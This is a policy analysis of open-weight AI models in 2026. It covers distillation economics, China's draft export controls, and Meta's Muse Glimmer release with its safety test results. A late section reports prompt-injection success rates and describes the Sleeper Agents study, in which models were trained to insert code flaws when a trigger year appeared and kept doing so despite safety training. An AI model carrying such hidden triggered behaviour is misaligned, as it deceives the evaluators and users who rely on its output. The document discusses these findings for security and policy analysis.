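Dean Ball makes a different case against open weights. He used to advise the White House on AI policy and now heads strategic futures at OpenAI, which has a stake in the question because it sells access to closed models. According to Stout, Ball responded to Kimi K3 by calling open-weight models "inherently decelerationist" because they discourage investment in frontier models. He predicted that a world dominated by open weights would end in "full AI communism", with the state providing AI as public infrastructure.

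The point about investment is the stronger one. Suppose a frontier model costs $F$ to develop and earns a profit of $m$ a month until a free equivalent appears after $L$ months. The company recovers its money only if

$$m\,L \ge F$$

If a frontier model cost $1 billion and made a profit of $200 million a month, it would have to stay ahead of free rivals for five months to recover its cost. Epoch AI estimates that the largest open-weight models lag by four or six months, depending on the test, so the model would recover its cost under one estimate but not the other. These amounts are invented, and a real company would keep some customers after a free rival appeared. But the example shows how faster open releases could make a frontier model unprofitable even if it was very useful while it led. If private investors then withdrew, the state might be the only funder left.

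Stout replies that free substitutes are no threat if customers keep paying for frontier models, and that customers who switch have decided the extra ability isn't worth the price. He also thinks companies can earn money elsewhere, as they did with Linux, the free operating system that Google used to build Android and that runs much of the cloud business.

This works well against an open model that someone developed independently. It works less well against one distilled from the product it replaces, since the copier avoids part of $F$ and can therefore charge less. Customers may then switch even if they valued the original at more than it cost to make. But the loss comes from the copying, so Ball's argument supports action against unauthorized distillation more than a rule against publishing weights. It also has no bearing on whether the government should test an open model for dangerous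 abilities. OpenAI itself signed the letter defending open weights about a week after Ball's comments spread.

### From September to December

Several later measures concerned safety at AI companies more generally. On September 29, Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed voluntary commitments on controls and audits for frontier models, according to Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026). In an executive order the same day, Trump told agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The order places no duties on companies.

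In early December the companies met officials again. iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026) reports that the companies have promised to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, and that they want an independent committee to meet by January 31, 2027, to judge whether they are keeping the agreement. Outside auditors could give American open models some of the scrutiny that the August framework left out, but the agreement doesn't bind Moonshot or Alibaba.

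The House committees' November report shows how much American companies already rely on Chinese open models. It found that American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token as Chinese ones through an API. DoorDash, one of three companies the committees studied, told them it treats a model's outputs as untrusted and checks its files against digital fingerprints. Uren finds the report vague about specific security risks. The report recommends chip controls, measures against distillation, and building up American open models so that companies have a domestic alternative.

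Chinese models may also have become less competitive with frontier models. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* cites Mozilla's September estimate that open-weight models were three to six months behind the frontier, and suggests that limits on chips and distillation could widen the gap for Chinese models to nine months. A longer gap would delay the need for a decision on testing open models but would not remove it.

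### If China stops publishing its best models

While the White House was exempting open models, China was moving towards reviewing some of them. In August, *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) described an emerging Chinese policy that would let developers release basic models freely, require a security review for frontier models, and keep the most sensitive models in China.

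On October 16, China's government proposed export controls that fit this description. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports that they would cover the weights of models that were trained on "important data" and either have at least 2 trillion parameters or rank in the world's top ten on measures such as performance and usage. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) also mentions a threshold of 10²⁶ training operations, and treats the use of important Chinese data as a separate ground for control. The controls would cover many more models if meeting one condition were enough.

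The draft does not cover open-source technology that is already public, and it would simplify procedures for other exports involving open-source AI, for example through automatic licences. But since the day of the announcement, exporters have had to register any transfer of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), which found no precedent for such an interim system. Thorbecke, in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, concludes that Beijing is making clear that it can stop the flow of open models but is not doing so.

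*A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, an October commentary from CNAS, treats the draft as a possible shift in China's long support for open weights and as a question of AI sovereignty for other countries. Existing models would keep working, so a hospital in Kenya that runs a Qwen model would not be affected at first. But it would lose access to later versions, and its model would soon be outdated.

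The draft controls would affect small models mostly through their teachers, the larger models whose outputs they are trained on. Qwen3.6-27B, the model that PrismML compressed for the iPhone, has less than a seventieth of the parameters needed to meet the draft's size threshold. Kimi K3 is well above it. If the weights of Kimi K3's successors stayed in China, foreign developers could not train students on those models' token probabilities. They might still be able to use the written answers, because China's Commerce Ministry said the controls would not cover access through APIs and apps. But they would need the Chinese company's permission, and it could cut them off.

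The start-ups and universities that cannot afford to train a large model would lose the most. Thorbecke thinks the effect could be even worse for foreign users than for China's own industry. Shivam writes that Indian businesses building on DeepSeek's and Alibaba's models don't know what they will be able to deploy or sell in future. According to CNAS (2026), many governments see open weights as the most practical way to avoid depending on a single supplier. If China withheld its best models and American companies did not publish comparable ones, those governments would have to choose between ageing open models and hosted services. CNAS argues that American services can offer them continuity in a crisis, but the June order gives foreign governments reason to doubt this.

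Some countries might be better off relying less on Chinese models in any case. Another article in Lawfare compares this reliance to dependence on Chinese telecoms, using the example of Ethiopia, which needed years and a rival supplier, also Chinese, to regain some bargaining power over its network. A model is easier to replace than a telephone network because another model can run on the same servers. But a country that can't train its own replacement depends on what companies in the United States, China and a few other places decide to publish.

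## Muse Glimmer and the case for American open models

On August 10, 2026, Meta released Muse Glimmer, giving countries in that position another American model to consider. It has 30 billion parameters, was trained using a much larger closed model and runs on a good home computer. Its Apache 2.0 licence lets anyone use, change or sell it. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, explained his reasons the same day in *The Future is for Everyone*, a 6,500-word essay on whether a few institutions will control the most powerful AI or everyone will have it.

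### How Meta made it

According to Meta's technical report, *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026), distillation began while the teacher, Muse Spark, was still in training. For each token, Meta saved Muse Spark's 256 highest raw scores, out of a vocabulary of 202,048. Muse Glimmer learned only to match those scores for the first 95% of its pretraining. Omitting the less likely tokens slightly distorts the record of Muse Spark's predictions, so Meta trained Muse Glimmer on the actual text for the last 5% to correct the distortion.

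In the later stages, the student imitated Muse Spark's successful solutions to reasoning and tool-use tasks, then wrote its own answers while Muse Spark rated every token. Meta found that this on-policy stage improved the reinforcement learning that followed.

Meta also deleted any solution that revealed which model had written it, so that Muse Glimmer wouldn't pick up Muse Spark's identity. This was a sensible precaution, but a company training on a rival's answers without permission could do the same, so a Chinese model that never calls itself Claude could still have been trained on Claude's answers.

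When Meta's engineers compared possible designs, they assumed about 550 training tokens per parameter for the type they chose. If the final model kept that ratio, it trained on 15 to 16 trillion tokens and used roughly 2.6 to 2.9 × 10²⁴ operations. That total is very close to that of the example student model used earlier to test the laws, and less than a third of the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

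The weights take up 55.7 GB at 16 bits each. To fit the model on machines with 32 GB of graphics memory, Meta searched over different levels of rounding for 418 parts of it. The best result stored 51 parts at 4 bits, 130 at 5 and 237 at 6, for a total of 19.65 GB. A companion model speeds up text generation by predicting 16 tokens at a time for the main model to check. Meta measured 233 tokens per second on an Nvidia RTX 5090 and 50 on a MacBook with an M5 Max chip, both with the companion model running.

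Muse Glimmer needs a PC with a strong consumer GPU or a high-end Mac. Its smallest official file is nearly three times the memory an iPhone lets one app use.

Muse Glimmer's closest rival is Qwen3.6-27B, the Chinese model on which Bonsai is based. In Meta's own results, Muse Glimmer beats it on 14 of 24 capability tests. It scores much higher in using tools through standard connections (75.5 compared with 62.5) and much lower in command-line work (51.7 compared with 60.7). A buyer who cared only about quality could reasonably choose either model.

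### What Meta tested and published

Meta's safety policy, the Advanced AI Scaling Framework, did not strictly apply to Muse Glimmer. Meta says the model falls outside the policy's definition of "Frontier AI" because it is generally less capable than Muse Spark. Company policies can therefore have the same gap as the laws and leave out a small model because of how it compares with a bigger one. Meta assessed Muse Glimmer anyway and rated it "moderate or lower" for chemical and biological risk, cyber attacks and loss of control.

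Only the first rating comes from tests of Muse Glimmer itself. Meta inferred the other two from Muse Spark 1.0, which had the same ratings and is broadly stronger. The inference is probably right, but a weaker model can still be better at one task, as o3-mini was at fixing software faults. Muse Glimmer scores 76% on the same test of software repair, so a direct test of its hacking skills would have been worth running.

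Chemistry and biology needed the most care because the teacher was most dangerous there. Meta judged in its *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* that Muse Spark had probably reached "high risk" in those fields before the company added safeguards. The table gives four of the six scores, in per cent, that Meta published for the student.

| Test | Muse Glimmer | Gemma 4 31B | Qwen3.6-27B | Kimi K3 |
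|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology (VCT) | 37.0 | 43.5 | 33.7 | 48.0 |
| Hazardous biology (WMDP) | 86.5 | 85.9 | 84.8 | 89.1 |
| Hazardous chemistry (WMDP) | 75.2 | 80.5 | 74.8 | 84.2 |
| Laboratory protocols (ProtocolQA) | 80.2 | 75.8 | 69.1 | 81.9 |

Across all six tests, Muse Glimmer ranked first among the three small models twice, second three times and last once. These rankings give no clear sign that its teacher model passed on an unusual amount of dangerous knowledge. On ProtocolQA, however, Muse Glimmer came within two points of a model over 90 times its size. That score may not be comparable with the 54% that experts reached in OpenAI's tests, because Meta may have used an easier version of ProtocolQA.

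Meta concluded that the release was "unlikely to materially enable new threats". It also ran tests on the obstacles that stop real attackers, but reported only their overall rating.

Meta and OpenAI each did part of what a good release test needs. Meta compared Muse Glimmer with other models of the same size, which OpenAI did not do for gpt-oss-20b. OpenAI tested the effects of hostile retraining, but Meta reports no such test in its model card. Meta trained Muse Glimmer to refuse harmful requests and recommends that developers add their own safeguards, but neither measure will stop someone determined to misuse the model.

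### The directors and the larger model

Zuckerberg also promised that a new independent committee of Meta's board would approve the safety criteria for model releases and audit whether each release meets them, according to Sources, a technology newsletter. Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) describes the same powers. Neither account mentions a power to stop a release, and the weights can't be retrieved if an audit finds a problem after publication. Zuckerberg also controls most of Meta's shareholder votes, so the directors who judge his releases depend on him for their seats. The committee could still be useful if it published its criteria so that outsiders could check them, which nobody outside OpenAI could do with that company's threshold for gpt-oss.

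Zuckerberg announced the committee on the day Muse Glimmer came out, so it presumably had no part in that release. Its first real test was the larger model he promised that day. *Meta Reopens Its Models* (Patience, 2026) points out that Meta had launched Muse Spark 1.2 as a closed model just five days before Muse Glimmer.

On October 15, 71 days after the closed launch, Meta published the weights of Muse Spark Open, which has 816 billion parameters, 42 billion of them used for each token, according to Mint's *Meta wants to challenge China’s AI dominance* (2026). Meta says it gave the model extra safety training because people can modify it, and that it met release criteria based on the company's Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework. It isn't clear whether the directors had approved those criteria. Arab48's *ميتا تتيح "ميوز سبارك" للتنزيل والتشغيل المحلي* (2026), citing SiliconANGLE, confirms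 that the open model is based on version 1.2 and adds that the stronger Muse Wonder models remain closed.

Meta calls Muse Spark Open the most capable American open-weight model. It scored 76.4 on a programming test, below Kimi K3's 85, but did better than K3 at choosing and using tools.

Models of this size usually run on rented servers, but Meta adapted this one to run on two Apple desktop computers with up to 512 GB of memory each, where no hosting company can monitor its use. A criminal organization could easily afford these computers, although they are expensive for a household.

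### Security through supply

Unlike people who would withhold small models to keep American AI capability at home, Zuckerberg wants to send it abroad. In his version of domestic control, American companies should publish good models so that the world's devices don't run somebody else's. Fortune (2026) reports that he presented Meta's open releases as critical to challenging DeepSeek and Moonshot, and asked Washington for support.

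In a post quoted in The Indian Express' *Meta launches Muse Glimmer* (2026), Zuckerberg wrote that foreign developers have an advantage because American ones face more restrictions on training data, and that "US policy must reduce this additional friction". He does not want to ban foreign open models, and he does not think restricting access to them would be effective. According to Entrepreneur's *Mark Zuckerberg Just Published a 6,500-Word Essay on AI*, he would rather have the government work closely with developers before a launch than set a fixed period for safety reviews.

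Griffin and Wagner, in *5 key takeaways from Mark Zuckerberg's 6,500-word manifesto on AI*, quote his broader argument that it is "inherently problematic" to treat "an extreme concentration of power" as the only safe path. But distributing AI widely is a separate goal from having American companies supply it, and would be fully achieved if everyone ran the Chinese model Qwen on their own machines.

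Others who aren't selling a model also argue for an American supply of open models. The researcher Nathan Lambert launched the ATOM Project (American Truly Open Models) in 2025. The campaign calls for American laboratories with at least 10,000 advanced chips to train models in the open. Its standard for openness is higher than Meta's because it includes releasing the training data. Meta did not release Muse Glimmer's training data and says only that it came from public sources, other companies and Meta's own products.

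Meta has an interest in the policies Zuckerberg requests, because looser data rules would lower its costs whatever their effect on national security. Patience sees the releases as a way to distribute Meta's AI on hardware that the company does not control. Griffin and Wagner recount that Meta had spent much of the previous year moving towards proprietary models. It still keeps its best models proprietary.

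Zuckerberg's defense of distillation fits badly with the rest of the American case. eWeek's *Meta Reopens AI Models as Zuckerberg Warns Against ‘Closed’ AI* quotes his principle that "you can learn from anything you can observe". Taken literally, that would cover Moonshot learning from Claude's answers. He could reply that buying answers through fake accounts is fraud, but that is an objection to the accounts, not the learning. Anthropic's Dario Amodei, by contrast, lists ending "industrial-scale distillation" among his company's priorities, according to The Indian Express' *Personal AI for everyone, billions for data centres*.

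Licensed distillation could settle part of this. The owner of a frontier model would sell permission to train small models on its answers, and would know who was buying. Meta already allows something similar for free, since it lists generating training data for other models among Muse Glimmer's intended uses. A start-up in Nairobi could train its own model on an American model's answers without breaking anyone's terms. Licences would do little about a Chinese company that no American developer would accept as a customer, but they would make honest buyers easier to identify.

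### What a developer keeps after release

The case for American open models assumes that a country gains influence when others run its models. That influence is slight once people have downloaded the weights.

A small fault in the release shows how little Meta can do about copies people have already downloaded. Early compressed files contained a template (the text that formats each conversation for the model) that could give the model conflicting instructions about how hard to think. Meta fixed the files on its page and asked people to download them again, but early users who missed the notice still have the faulty version.

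Alibaba has just as little control over downloaded copies of Qwen. Advocates of American supply can't consistently treat open weights as a source of power for China when Chinese companies release them and as harmless when American companies do.

The developer still has influence over the next version and over how people get used to working with the current one. It chooses which languages a model handles well, how it describes a disputed border, which chips it runs on fastest and which paid services connect to it most easily. Most users will leave those defaults alone. This influence is real, but it is more like a textbook publisher's influence over readers than control over a power grid.

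Android seems to offer a stronger precedent, but much of the world's phone industry depends on Google mostly for the apps and services it keeps proprietary, not for the basic Android code it gives away. After the Commerce Department restricted exports to Huawei in 2019, the company could still use Android's open code. But it lost Google's app store, maps and other services on new phones, and its sales outside China suffered badly.

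A downloaded model has no equivalent of the app store. Programs that run models locally generally accept requests in the format popularized by OpenAI's API, and Meta's instructions for Muse Glimmer use it too. A developer can often replace one model with another by changing a name in a settings file. The comparison would be stronger if Meta or Alibaba tied its open models to an online service that customers needed, such as a marketplace for agents. Foreign governments would then have reason to fear the American version as well, since an American order cut off Huawei's access.

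### Downloads and dependence

Advocates on both sides often measure influence by adoption, and Muse Glimmer's early figures look impressive. About two weeks after the release, Meta's *Muse Glimmer* collection on Hugging Face showed 521,000 for the main version, apparently its downloads. The page for the compressed files showed 136,783 downloads in a month.

The full version, which needs about 64 GB of graphics memory, seems to have been downloaded almost four times as often as the files that fit on a gaming card, which is odd for a model meant for home computers. The two counts may cover different dates, and many people get compressed copies from other sites. Even so, servers and professional developers probably account for a large share of the downloads.

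Downloads are a poor measure of how many people use a model. A company whose test system fetches the files ten times a day adds 300 downloads a month without adding a user. Another company may download the model once and serve a million customers. Copies passed along on a memory stick aren't counted.

Dependence is harder still to measure, because it depends on how much a user would lose by switching. A student who has tried Muse Glimmer for an afternoon would lose nothing, while a bank that has retrained Qwen on its own records, tested it for a year and shown the results to a regulator would have to repeat most of that work. Counts of derivative models reflect dependence better than download counts do, so Qwen's share of about 40% of new derivatives is more worrying for American companies than any download figure. But many derivatives are experiments that nobody uses. A survey asking businesses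 how long they would need to replace their current model would be better evidence than either count.

### Hidden behaviour in foreign weights

The supply argument would be much stronger if Chinese weights contained deliberate traps. The term covers several things, and the evidence for each is very different.

Ordinary weaknesses are easy to show. Meta tested attacks that hide instructions in material an agent reads, such as an email. The attacks succeeded 40.3% of the time against Qwen3.6-27B, 28.4% against Muse Glimmer and 25.6% against Gemma 4. In a test of whether a model reveals personal information it should keep private, Qwen's violation rate was 53.4%, about twice Muse Glimmer's and more than four times Gemma's. Meta is a competitor, but others can repeat its tests. The results are good reasons to prefer either American model for an agent that reads private email, but nothing about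 them suggests sabotage.

The Manhattan Institute cites tests in which some Chinese models wrote less secure code for some users than for others, which comes closer to hidden behaviour. A developer could have caused this deliberately. It could also be a side effect, if training a model to treat certain political subjects as unwelcome made its work worse whenever those subjects came up. The code is equally unsafe either way, but only a deliberate cause would be evidence of a hostile plan.

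A deliberate trap is possible. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and to insert flaws when it gave 2024. Ordinary safety training failed to remove the behaviour, and a tester who didn't think of changing the year would have found nothing wrong. This supports the House committees' warning that normal evaluations might miss such a problem, but it doesn't show that Alibaba has planted a trap in Qwen.

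The damage a trap could do depends on what the model can access. A model that summarizes documents on an unconnected laptop has no way to send them to anyone. The same trap could do far more damage in Muse Glimmer and its rivals, which are built to run commands, send messages and use other software. Limiting what an agent may do without a person's approval would help, regardless of where the weights came from.

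Choosing an American product does not remove the security concerns, since it may be built from Chinese weights, as Bonsai is. The Indian and Brazilian governments also have no better way to rule out a backdoor in Muse Glimmer than the US government has with Qwen. Open training data would give all three more to inspect, which favours the ATOM Project's standard.

### Two appeals to national security

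Advocates of withholding and advocates of supply both say they are protecting the United States, but they recommend opposite actions, partly because they have different users in mind. Those who favor withholding worry about the few people who would do the most harm, since even one may be enough, while those who favor supply are thinking of the millions of businesses, schools and public offices that need a model for ordinary work.

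The stakes of releasing Muse Glimmer itself were low for both sides of the debate, because Qwen3.6-27B and Gemma 4 already offered roughly the same abilities at the same size. Withholding it would have denied an attacker very little. Foreign users also gained little from its release, since they already had an American alternative in Gemma 4.

The conflict is sharpest when an American company has a small model that is clearly better than any foreign one. Foreign users would then have the strongest reason to adopt it, and foreign developers and criminals would gain the most from getting it. Whether publishing the weights helps or harms the country depends on what the model does better, so a general judgment about open models can't resolve the conflict. A model that is better at Swahili or bookkeeping could win users abroad without helping an attacker much. The case for withholding the weights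 is much stronger if the model is better at finding software flaws, at least until defenders have used it to find and fix them.

Meta's practice is a rough compromise. It sells access to its best models and publishes weaker ones. With Muse Spark 1.2, it waited ten weeks between the two steps. Such a delay drives away few foreign users unless a rival releases something better in the meantime. It improves security only if someone uses the time, for instance to retrain the model as an attacker would and show outsiders the results before Meta releases the weights.
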